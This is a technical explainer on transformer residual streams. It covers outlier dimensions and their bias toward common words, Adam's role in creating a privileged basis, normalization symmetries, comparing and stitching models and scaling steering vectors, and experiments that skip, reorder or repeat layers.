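Suppose channel $i$ is an outlier dimension, so $c_i$ is large for almost every input. Its effect on the prediction then depends on column $i$ of the matrix, which has one entry per token. In most outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B, an open model with 5,120 channels, these entries are much more strongly related to word frequency than in ordinary channels. If $c_i$ is always positive and common words have higher entries, the product raises the logits of common words. The same happens if $c_i$ is always negative and common words have lower entries.

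In Pythia 12B, the 36 outlier dimensions together add about 5 to the logit of a word like "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150. The other 5,084 dimensions contribute about as much when the model predicts such a word.

The model must therefore overcome this push whenever a rarer word is right. Macocco and colleagues considered two ways it could do so. The outlier dimensions could change sign and lower the score of "the", or they could keep raising it while the other channels raise the right word's score further. In passages where the model predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the score of "the", but the other channels added more to the score of "States". The outlier dimensions behave like a fixed bias toward common words, which the rest of the vector corrects.

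To test this, they set the outlier dimensions to zero and counted correct predictions and distinct predicted tokens over 50,000 passages.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, before → after | Distinct tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
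| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

In the first five models, accuracy fell and predictions became more varied, as expected if the model loses a bias toward a few common words. Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the reverse test, with only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7% of the time. With only 36 random channels left, accuracy was below 0.1%.

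The last three models don't fit this pattern. OPT and Gemma have extreme channels whose contributions to the logits cancel out, so removing them hardly matters. StableLM needs its outlier dimensions, but its predictions became less varied without them. Puccetti and colleagues had also found that BERT predicted common words more often, not less, after losing its outlier dimensions. The two studies used different kinds of model and different definitions, so their results may well reflect different mechanisms.

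Where these values arise matters for comparing residual streams. The formula above uses the state after the final normalization, and Macocco and colleagues found that this normalization's learned scales are often unusually large in the outlier dimensions. Some channels may therefore be less extreme in the stream itself than after normalization. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, the boost seems to come only from the last feed-forward block, which writes to the stream. In most of the models, many of the last-layer outlier dimensions are ordinary channels in earlier layers.

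### Why the extremes line up with single channels

A bias toward common words doesn't require an outlier dimension. The model could spread the same constant in small amounts across all its channels, and the dot product with the unembedding matrix would be the same. Anthropic used this rotation argument to look for whatever makes individual channels special.

Anthropic measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that shows how heavily a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For a vector with $d$ channels, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

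$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 .$$

If features point in random directions, the channel values should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far higher in every layer. Randomly rotating the same vectors brought it to almost exactly 3.

LayerNorm was one possible cause, because its mean subtraction and learned scales depend on the choice of channels. Anthropic tested this by training a model with RMSNorm and a single learned scale, which treats all directions alike, and found extremes at least as strong as with LayerNorm.

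Rounding error was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help to keep large features in their own channels. But rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss less than changing the random seed did.

Anthropic then trained two models with fixed rotations between the blocks and the stream. One used the same rotation for every block, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and each write. Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. The extremes reappeared in the shared-rotation model when its vectors were rotated back into the blocks' coordinates, but they almost disappeared in the model with separate rotations. So the extremes follow the coordinates of the weight matrices and depend on many layers sharing those coordinates.

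That left Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight $w_i$, one of its gradient ($m_i$) and one of the squared gradient ($v_i$), and updates the weight by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On the first step the ratio is about 1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount however small its gradient.

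The direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. If two weights have a gradient of (1, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent steps almost straight along the first axis, while Adam moves both weights equally, at 45 degrees to that axis. If the same problem is described with axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.78, −0.64). Adam again moves equally along both axes, but these moves now combine into a step straight along the old first axis.

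Anthropic did not claim proof, since an unknown cause was still possible. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested Adam's role directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which has no per-weight scaling. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. At that loss, the Adam model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was over 100, while the SGD model's had stayed near 0 throughout training.

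This is strong evidence for that model. Caples and Neuhaus call it conclusive, but it is a single comparison at a very small scale. Other papers report supporting evidence. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found higher kurtosis with Adam than with SGD, even in a simple image classifier without attention. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) greatly reduced the extremes in transformers by having the optimizer compute its averages in rotated coordinates.

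*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, in which rotated models trained normally, but the two experiments rotated different things. Anthropic rotated the vectors passing between blocks, so Adam still updated the weight matrices in their usual coordinates. Maes and colleagues also found some structured rotations that did no harm, and Anthropic's may have a similarly mild effect. Adam could benefit from the coordinates of the weights without needing outlier dimensions in the residual stream.

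It remains unclear why Adam produces a few huge channels, and Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question. Adam's first steps have the same size in every coordinate, which would seem to spread values out.

### Do both explanations hold at once?

The two explanations are easy to combine. Word frequency explains why a large, nearly constant vector at the output would help a model, and Adam explains why that vector lies along a few channels. An SGD model with low kurtosis could still have the vector, since rotating a vector can lower its kurtosis without changing its length. If both explanations are right, the SGD model should have a strong constant direction that favors common words and is spread over all its channels, but Caples and Neuhaus didn't look for one.

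The training history of Pythia 12B is consistent with this explanation. At step 500, the model had one outlier dimension and already overpredicted common words like "the" and "and". The number of outlier dimensions rose from 22 to 38 around steps 3,000 to 4,000, but removing them didn't reduce accuracy much until later. The preference for common words therefore came first, and the outlier dimensions later came to produce it. Only 11 of the 38 outlier dimensions from step 4,000 were still outliers at the end of training, so different channels filled this role at different times.

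*Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2 scale transformers*, another forum post, shows that which channel becomes extreme can depend on chance. In one model with 768 channels, the random starting vector for "the" happened to be −3.7 in channel 275. Because "the" makes up more than 3% of the text, this shifted the channel's average. The first training step lowered the unembedding entries in channel 275 for words that often follow "the", many of which are common. Pushing the channel further down now raised the logits of common words, so on the next step the feed-forward blocks did this for 98% of inputs. The loop repeated, and by step 600 the channel alone produced roughly the overall word frequencies.

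The post also includes a two-channel toy model trained with plain gradient descent. With ordinary random starting values, the frequency information spread over both channels. When one channel started at 10, it came to dominate. So a large enough difference in starting values can favor one channel even without Adam. Caples and Neuhaus's SGD model suggests that ordinary random differences are too small to do this on their own, but this is a guess because the two setups differ in many ways.

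Adam can also produce extreme dimensions that do nothing useful at the output, which may be the case in OPT and Gemma. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the extreme dimensions in these models instead serve a purpose closer to that of massive activations.

### What two separately trained models should have in common

If outlier dimensions exist because text is full of common words, two models trained on similar text should both have them, and the dimensions should serve the same function in each. If they are only a by-product of the Adam optimizer, an outlier dimension in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

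Neither explanation predicts that the same channel numbers will be extreme in different models. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam's path changes when the axes are rotated, but not when they are reordered or flipped in sign. Adam therefore favors channels over other directions, but not channel 308 over channel 309. Which channels become extreme must depend on the random starting values and the data.

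Models trained from different starting weights can develop different outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues found outlier dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base, and 218 and 674 in a version that other researchers had retrained from different starting weights. The number of outlier dimensions can also change. The published BERT-medium has two, but Kovaleva and colleagues got only one when they trained their own copy. Sharing starting weights helps but doesn't guarantee a match. Of the three models that Puccetti and colleagues trained from the same starting weights, the two trained on intact sentences shared outlier dimension 378, while the one trained on sentences with swapped words developed 353 and 362. Outlier dimensions match best when one model starts from another's trained weights, as with GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning.

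The evidence for a shared function is less direct. In five of the eight models Macocco and colleagues studied, outlier dimensions favor common words, but the words differ between models. When only those dimensions are kept, OLMo mostly predicts "the" and spaces, while Llama most often predicts "in", commas and opening parentheses. A cleaner test would compare how much the outlier dimensions add to each word's logit in two models that differ only in their random seed.

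As with spike channels, reordering can't align models that have different numbers of outlier dimensions, such as Pythia with 36 and Llama with 12. An affine map can, because it can combine or split channels. Its added vector can also supply the constant part of the receiver's outlier dimensions, even if the sender has nothing similar, but the part that varies from token to token must come from information in the sender's state.

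## What does normalization hide from the layers that read the stream?

An affine map between two models produces a raw residual stream, but the receiving model's blocks read only a normalized copy. Normalization affects a token with a massive activation very differently from an ordinary token.

Consider a model with 4,096 channels and RMSNorm, and a token whose values all have a magnitude of 1, some positive and some negative. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared value. Here that is 1, so the next block reads the vector unchanged. Now raise one channel to 2,000. The root mean square becomes

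$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}095\cdot 1^2 + 2{,}000^2}{4{,}096}} \approx 31.3.$$

After normalization, the ordinary channels reach the next block at about 0.03 and the spike at about 64. No channel can exceed 64, because a normalized vector with 4,096 channels always has a length of 64. Doubling the spike from 2,000 to 4,000 before normalization would leave its normalized value at about 64 and halve the values of the other channels.

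The same addition to the stream therefore has different effects on the two tokens. If a block adds 1 to an ordinary channel with value 1, the normalized value that the next block reads rises from 1 to 2 on the ordinary token, but only from 0.03 to 0.06 on the spike token. If a block adds 100 to the spike's channel, the normalized value of that channel jumps to 54 on the ordinary token and the other channels fall to 0.54. On the spike token, the normalized spike changes by less than 0.01 and the other channels shrink by 5%.

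Both cases follow from one approximation. For a small addition $\delta$ to a vector $h$ with root mean square $r$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h+\delta) - \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) \approx \frac{\delta - (\delta\cdot\hat h)\,\hat h}{r}, \qquad \hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The next block receives only the part of the addition perpendicular to the existing vector, divided by $r$. On a spike token, $r$ is large and $\hat h$ points almost entirely along the spike channels.

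The contrast is even greater in Llama 2 7B, where an ordinary channel of a spike token reaches the next block at roughly 0.005.

Outlier dimensions also shrink the other channels, but much less than massive activations do. If the ordinary channels have size 0.2, one outlier dimension at 8 shrinks them by about 15%, and ten shrink them by about 55%. Larger weights in the next block can make up for this because it happens on nearly every token, but no fixed weights can make up for a factor of 31 that applies to one token and not to its neighbors.

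Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, measured this effect in transformers that generate video. In Wan2.1-1.3B, they changed the spike channel for tokens in the first frame and near the edges of later frames. When they set it to zero, the next attention and feed-forward blocks added 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as normal to those tokens. When they enlarged it to 2.5 times the channel's highest value, the blocks added about half as much as normal. The feed-forward output for tokens in the interior of the frames stayed near normal.

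A spike need not shrink a block's output, since the normalized vector has the same length however large the spike is. The output presumably shrank here because these blocks respond less to the spike channel than to the channels that normalization scaled down. A block in a language model can respond strongly to a spike, as attention heads do when they turn the near-constant spike vector into an attention sink.

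### Scale and rotation

If normalization hides a difference from every block, two models can differ in that way and still make identical predictions.

The simplest such difference is scale. If we multiply the token embeddings and every block's output by the same positive constant $g$, every running total becomes $gh$ instead of $h$. RMSNorm removes the $g$, so each block computes the same thing as before, up to the point where its output is rescaled.

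This is very slightly inexact in real models, which add a small constant $\epsilon$ inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. With that term,

$$\frac{gh}{\sqrt{\lVert gh\rVert^2/d+\epsilon}} = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/d+\epsilon/g^2}},$$

so rescaling the stream is equivalent to changing $\epsilon$. A typical $\epsilon$ is around $10^{-5}$, while channels of size 0.2 have a mean square of 0.04, so the difference rarely matters. Rotation has no such problem. As *GLF-Q* (2026) shows, it remains an exact symmetry with $\epsilon$ present, because it doesn't change $\lVert h\rVert$ at all.

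Rotation does require one preparatory step, which moves the learned scales, or gains, out of RMSNorm. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, $n(h)$ the normalized vector without gains and $W$ the next weight matrix, then

$$W\,(D\,n(h)) = (WD)\,n(h).$$

An engineer can store $WD$ as the new weight matrix and set all the gains to 1. This is called folding the gains.

Now write a block as $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$, where $\sigma$ stands for whatever happens between its input and output weights. Choose any rotation $Q$, and replace the block with $F'(x) = Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,Q^\top x)$. Since $n(Qh) = Q\,n(h)$ and $Q^\top Q$ is the identity,

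$$Qh + F'(n(Qh)) = Qh + Q\,F(n(h)) = Q\,\bigl(h + F(n(h))\bigr).$$

If the state before the block is a rotated copy of the original, the state after it is too. Rotating the embeddings therefore rotates the state at every block, and the unembedding matrix undoes the rotation at the end.

*SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, introduced this result under the name computational invariance. It uses a different rotation for each block, which requires an extra matrix in the residual connection to convert the running total between coordinate systems. An unmodified transformer has no such matrix, so all its blocks must share one rotation and one scale. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) combines the rotation and the scale into a single change from $h$ to $gQh$.

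The two streams don't need the same width. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that $Q$ can be a tall rectangular matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. Such a matrix places a stream of 2,048 channels inside one of 4,096 without changing any length or angle, and the model's predictions stay the same. A difference in width is therefore not in itself evidence that two models use incompatible formats.

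### Separate gains leave only reordering and sign flips

Models normally store their normalization gains separately from the weights that read the stream. This matters for tracking individual channels, because with separate gains, most rotations of the stream change the model's output.

Take two channels with gains 1 and 3, and rotate the stream by 45 degrees. The gains would have to become

$$Q\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}Q^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

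The off-diagonal entries mix the two channels, and a normalization layer cannot represent them because it has only one gain per channel. If both gains were 3, the matrix would stay diagonal and the rotation would work.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves the general rule that if no two channels have equal gains in every normalization layer, the only rotations and reflections left are signed permutations, which reorder the channels and flip the signs of any number of them. The condition held in all five public checkpoints Sweeney checked. Some single layers had channels with equal gains, but no pair of channels matched in all of a model's normalization layers.

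These are also the changes that, as Singh showed, leave Adam's path unaffected, so a channel's number and sign are arbitrary. Channel 17 in one model could be channel 203 with the opposite sign in another model that makes exactly the same predictions.

Correcting the order of channels but not their signs can make a transferred add-on ineffective. Sweeney took a small add-on for Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and moved it to a copy of the model with randomly reordered and sign-flipped channels. The add-on scored 94.5% on the original model and 94.4% on the copy when both order and signs were corrected. With only the order corrected, it scored 52.3%, about the same as the model without the add-on and below the 62.2% it scored with no correction.

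### What LayerNorm's mean subtraction changes

Subtracting the mean removes one direction from a layer's input. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies it as the all-ones direction, in which every channel changes by the same amount.

Flipping the sign of a single channel is no longer harmless under LayerNorm, although flipping all the signs at once is still safe. For example, the vector (1, 1, 1, −3) has a mean of zero, and LayerNorm turns it into about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73). Flipping the last sign gives (1, 1, 1, 3), which has a mean of 1.5, and LayerNorm now returns about (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73). The first three outputs change sign even though their inputs stayed the same.

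Sweeney tested both rules numerically. Permitted changes moved the output scores of seven models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved its output scores by 105.8.

Moving the mean subtraction out of LayerNorm removes the restriction. *SliceGPT* subtracts the mean from everything the model writes to the stream, so the mean is always zero, LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm, and any rotation works.

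| | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Gains separate | Reorder channels, flip any signs | Reorder channels, flip all signs together |
| Gains folded | Any rotation or reflection | Any that keeps the all-ones direction or reverses it |
| Gains folded, mean removed from all writes | Not equivalent to the original model | Any rotation or reflection |

Normalization removes any uniform positive scaling of the stream, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. LayerNorm also removes the stream's component along the all-ones direction, so no block can read it. Two GPT-2-style models could differ in that component by any amount and still make the same predictions. A researcher who compares their raw streams should subtract each vector's mean first, or the comparison will include a component that neither model uses.

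A spike also affects LayerNorm's mean subtraction. In the 4,096-channel example, a spike of 2,000 raises the mean by about 0.5, so LayerNorm would shift every ordinary channel down by half its original size before dividing by about 31.

### An affine map is not a change of coordinates

An affine map can stretch a vector and add a constant to it, but neither operation is a symmetry of a normalized model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which studies what an outsider can learn about a model's hidden states from its outputs, encounters this restriction in one of its proofs. The proof works with any invertible matrix when the model has no normalization layers, but requires an orthogonal matrix when it does.

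Even with two channels, a weight matrix applied after RMSNorm can't always undo a stretch. Suppose a map triples the first channel and leaves the second alone. RMSNorm gives the same output for (1, 0) before and after the stretch, and likewise for (0, 1). A matrix that undid the stretch would have to leave both outputs unchanged, so it could only be the identity. But RMSNorm sends (1, 1) to (1, 1) and its stretched version, (3, 1), to about (1.34, 0.45), and the identity doesn't map the second output back to the first.

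The general argument is short. Suppose that an invertible matrix $A$ changes the stream and that some matrix $B$ describes the effect after normalization, so that $n(Ah) = B\,n(h)$ for every $h$. Writing out both sides gives

$$A^{-1}B\,h = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert Ah\rVert}\,h.$$

The matrix $A^{-1}B$ therefore only rescales each vector. A matrix can do this to every vector only if it rescales them all by the same factor. So $\lVert Ah\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ is constant, and $A$ must be a rotation or reflection times a scale.

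Adding a constant vector $b$ fails for a different reason. RMSNorm gives the same output for $h$ and $2h$, but generally not for $h+b$ and $2h+b$, so no later correction can recover the output RMSNorm would have given without $b$. LayerNorm cancels $b$ only if $b$ adds the same number to every channel.

This is another argument against scores such as CCA, which ignore stretches along individual directions. Two streams that differ by such a stretch are not interchangeable in a model with normalization, and rewriting the weights cannot fix this. Linear CKA ignores the same changes that rewritten weights can absorb in an RMSNorm model with folded gains, but it also ignores constant offsets.

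The proof rules out a map that is exact for every possible vector. A trained stitch only has to work on the vectors that occur in practice, and it can succeed between models that no symmetry connects. Sweeney fitted several kinds of map between two separately trained models of the same size, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 70,656 states. The measure was $R^2$ on new text, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

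| Map | $R^2$ on new text |
|---|---|
| No change | −0.97 |
| Reordering | −0.74 |
| Any rotation or reflection | 0.15 |
| Any linear map (ridge regression) | 0.47 |

The two models differ by more than a change of coordinates, as expected, since they compute different functions. A map that can stretch directions explains about three times as much of the variance as the best rotation, so much of the gain from an affine stitch between these models goes beyond undoing an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Fine-tuned copies of one model are much easier to compare. When Sweeney matched the channels of such pairs by their activity, between 96.2% and 100% of channels matched the channel with the same index.

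### A rotation removes outlier dimensions but not outlier tokens

Suppose we rotate the example vector with a matrix whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. The spike of 2,000 in one channel becomes a contribution of about 31 in size to each of the 4,096 channels, so no channel stands out any more. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models in this way so that they can run on 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values and represent extremes poorly.

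The token itself still stands out because the rotation doesn't change its vector's length, which is about 2,001, compared with 64 for an ordinary token. RMSNorm therefore still divides the vector by 31.3, and the next block receives the token's ordinary content at the same small fraction of its original size.

Whether a dimension is an outlier therefore depends on the chosen coordinates, while an outlier token is identified by its vector's length and remains an outlier in any rotated version of the model. The same rotation turns an outlier dimension that stays at 8 on every token into a constant contribution of 0.125 or −0.125 in every channel. This removes the column of eights but does not change the length of the average vector it belonged to.

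Rotating a model first doesn't reduce a spike's effect on a comparison that is invariant to rotation. Linear CKA, for example, gives the same score whether the spike occupies one channel or is spread across all of them. Rotation can, however, completely change a comparison of individual channels, such as a list of the largest ones.

### How much does scale differ in practice?

The overall scale of a model's residual stream has almost no effect on its predictions, so separately trained models can have different scales. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides an indirect measurement of this scale through steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. For 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's plural, Nadaf averaged the last token's state over prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over prompts without them. The table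 shows the average lengths of the resulting vectors at the layers where they worked best.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 283.1 | 277.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 9.7 | 12.6 |

The base Gemma's vectors are about 29 times as long as the base Mistral's, but this doesn't make them stronger. Even within a single model, a vector's length was almost uncorrelated with how well it worked on differently worded prompts (correlations between −0.09 and 0.13). Nadaf suggests that differences in architecture and normalization explain the gap in length between families. A map that preserves lengths would put a Gemma vector of length 283 into a Mistral stream where vectors of length about 10 have the same kind of function.

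Scale can also mislead comparisons within one model family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) steered Qwen3 models of different sizes toward concepts such as Paris. Before scaling, the steering vectors were 12% to 27% as long as the stream vectors they were added to, with no consistent trend by model size. The same nominal strength could therefore produce a change more than twice as large, relative to the stream, in one model as in another.

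Steering seemed to work better in larger models when its strength was measured in these raw units. Wu and colleagues then set the strength to a fixed fraction of the receiving vector's length, using separate concepts to choose the best layer and fraction for each model. The trend was no longer significant, although a moderate increase with size remained possible. Units weren't the only cause of the trend, since a stricter measure of success also removed it even in raw units.

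Within one layer of one model, the vectors of ordinary tokens are much more similar in length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the last token's state for 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was between 2.5% and 7.3% of the average. It was higher in some layers, reaching 16.5% in an early layer of Falcon 7B and 14.6% in a later layer of GPT-OSS-20B. These figures exclude first tokens, where most spikes occur, and come from one set of questions.

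Normalization is much less of an obstacle for ordinary tokens because their vectors cluster tightly in length. A spread of 7% is small beside the factor of 31 in the worked example. When the vectors in a layer have nearly the same length, RMSNorm divides them by nearly the same number, so it acts almost like a fixed rescaling. A linear map that reproduces the receiver's usual lengths then works about equally well before or after normalization. The mathematical objection to affine maps matters most for tokens of unusual length.

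Anyone who moves a vector between models should therefore measure the typical length of the residual vectors for ordinary tokens at the receiving model's target layer, and set the vector's length as a fraction of that. Matching lengths does not correct a rotation, a reordering of dimensions or a flipped sign, so direction has to be handled separately.

Spike tokens need an exception, because a steering vector scaled to a fraction of their length is far too large. In the worked example, a steering vector at 10% strength has length 6.4 on an ordinary token and 200 on the spike token. The next block receives the same proportion of steering vector in both cases. But once a step-down block cancels the spike, the vector of length 200 remains beside ordinary content of length 64.

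## Why can middle layers be moved when the first and last cannot?

The crudest compatibility test, skipping or swapping layers, began with image networks. In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that ResNets, which are image classifiers with residual connections, kept working after any single layer was deleted, while networks without residual connections did not. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on a language model in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised the model's perplexity.

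Residual connections partly explain why middle layers can be moved, because removing a layer takes only that layer's addition out of the stream. But this is also true of the first layer, so something else must make the first and last layers different.

### Skipping, shuffling and parallel layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried much rougher changes, mainly on Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, which has 24 layers. They did not retrain Llama, but BERT's standard evaluation includes some fine-tuning, so BERT had a chance to adapt.

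They first skipped a single layer of Llama, or swapped it with the next one, and measured how well the model predicted words. The model tolerated both changes except in the first and last few layers. Then they kept a few layers at each end in place and changed all the layers in between. For Llama, they took the median score over five benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the unmodified model. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful.

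| What happens to the middle layers |
|---|
| They run side by side, the model averages their outputs, and the average goes through them again, for three passes in all |
| They run one after another in random order |
| They run in reverse order |
| They run side by side once, and the model averages their outputs |
| The model skips them |
| Copies of the center layer replace them |

Running the middle layers in the wrong order worked better than skipping them. So a middle layer can still add something useful when its input comes from a layer it never followed in training. This is good evidence that the middle layers use the residual stream in the same way. But they don't all do the same job, because performance quickly fell to the level of guessing when copies of the center layer replaced the other middle layers.

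Parallel running has a side effect that may explain why repeated passes help. If $G_j(h)$ is everything that layer $j$ adds to the stream $h$, then averaging the output states of $M$ layers gives

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} G_j(h).$$

Each layer's addition shrinks by a factor of $M$. After $k$ passes, the total is roughly $k/M$ of what the layers would add in a normal run, so it takes about $M$ passes to restore the normal size. Sun, Pickett and colleagues did find that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. They attribute this to some layers contributing only after others have prepared the input, but the smaller additions could also be part of the reason.

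Order mattered most for mathematics and reasoning. In one example, Llama with its middle layers run in parallel set up a word problem correctly but miscalculated 3 × $16.50 as $50.50. Skipping a given share of the layers had a similar effect in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made smaller changes in more models. They deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which had 12 to 48 layers. When the change was away from the ends of the network, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Swapping layers did less harm than deleting one.

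Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in all eight models. The damaged models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

Lad and colleagues also tested whether a layer writes the same thing from its new position by comparing the output of each attention and feed-forward block in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL before and after a swap. The cosine similarity was generally high, although it fell for attention blocks in the second half of Pythia. High similarity is more direct evidence of a shared format than a benchmark score, since a model can sometimes get the right answer without using the output of a layer that has stopped working.

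### Running layers twice

Repeating a block of layers is a harsher test in one respect, because it sends a later layer's output back to an earlier one. In late 2023, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face built Goliath-120b by alternating segments of about 16 layers from two fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 70B. The segments overlapped, so the output of layer 16 in one copy went into layer 8 of the other. The model still worked, and Ng (2026) describes this in *LLM Neuroanatomy* as one of the two observations behind his experiments.

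Ng took Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, and tried every way of running one contiguous block of layers twice. He scored the 3,240 variants on 16 difficult arithmetic questions and on social scenarios in which the model had to rate people's emotions. The best variant ran layers 45 to 51 twice, counting from zero. Ng then made the same change to a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted it to a public leaderboard with six other benchmarks. The model's average score rose from about 43.6 to 44.75, and five of the six scores improved. The largest gain was from about 20.1 to 23.7, a relative increase that Ng reports as 17.72%.

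These gains are modest, but they are unlikely to be an artifact of the search, because Ng did not use the leaderboard tasks to choose the block. But Sun, Pickett and colleagues found no improvement from repeating layers in Llama 2 7B.

Repeating the first few layers of Qwen2-72B, or almost any of the last 20, hurt its arithmetic. But repeating any of the last 10 layers made almost no difference on the emotion scenarios. Lad and colleagues saw benchmark scores improve when they doubled each layer in a group about 80% to 90% of the way through a model. How much changing the last layers hurts a model evidently depends on the task and the kind of change.

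Repeating a single layer almost never helped, so Ng proposed that middle layers form circuits that must run as a whole. His follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), weakens this explanation. In Qwen3.5-27B, he compared his best candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the combined score by 0.112, which is most of the 0.129 gained by repeating layers 26 to 33.

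In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) took each contiguous block of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, either skipped it or ran it twice, and measured accuracy on questions from six subject areas. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated any block that combined layers from before and after layer 6. After layer 25, skipping changed from harmful to roughly neutral. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy.

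Westerhoff and colleagues compared this map with a map of similarity between layers. To make the second map, they converted the stream at each depth into a probability distribution over next tokens and measured how much the distributions differed. The same two boundaries appeared in both maps. They call the result correlational, and it comes from one model and one benchmark.

### Explanation one: the end layers do special jobs

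Lad and colleagues propose that a model processes text in four overlapping stages. The early layers combine fragments of words and nearby tokens into larger units. The next layers build features of the text, such as which meaning of "bank" applies. From about the middle onward, layers turn these features into candidates for the next token, and the final layers remove the unlikely ones.

Their evidence for the early stage is that attention in the early layers concentrates on nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, they found a head in layer 2 that moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece. For the second stage, they trained simple classifiers on each layer's state to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, although predictions read from the stream at that depth were still very uncertain.

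The evidence for the last two stages comes from the feed-forward blocks. Some of their hidden units raise the probability of particular tokens, and others lower it. Units that raise probabilities become common around the middle of the network and peak at about 85% of its depth. After that, units that lower probabilities predominate.

Lad and colleagues explain the first layer's importance by treating it as an extension of the embedding table that converts a token's starting vector into the format the other layers use. Without that conversion, every later layer receives the wrong kind of input. They overstate slightly when they call the first layer a function of the current token only, because its attention block can already read earlier tokens, but the basic idea doesn't depend on that detail.

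The middle layers can change places because they refine the same features in small steps. Lad and colleagues found some support for this when they moved feed-forward blocks one place earlier. In the feature-building stage, a moved block's output resembled the output of the block it replaced more than it resembled the moved block's own output in its usual place.

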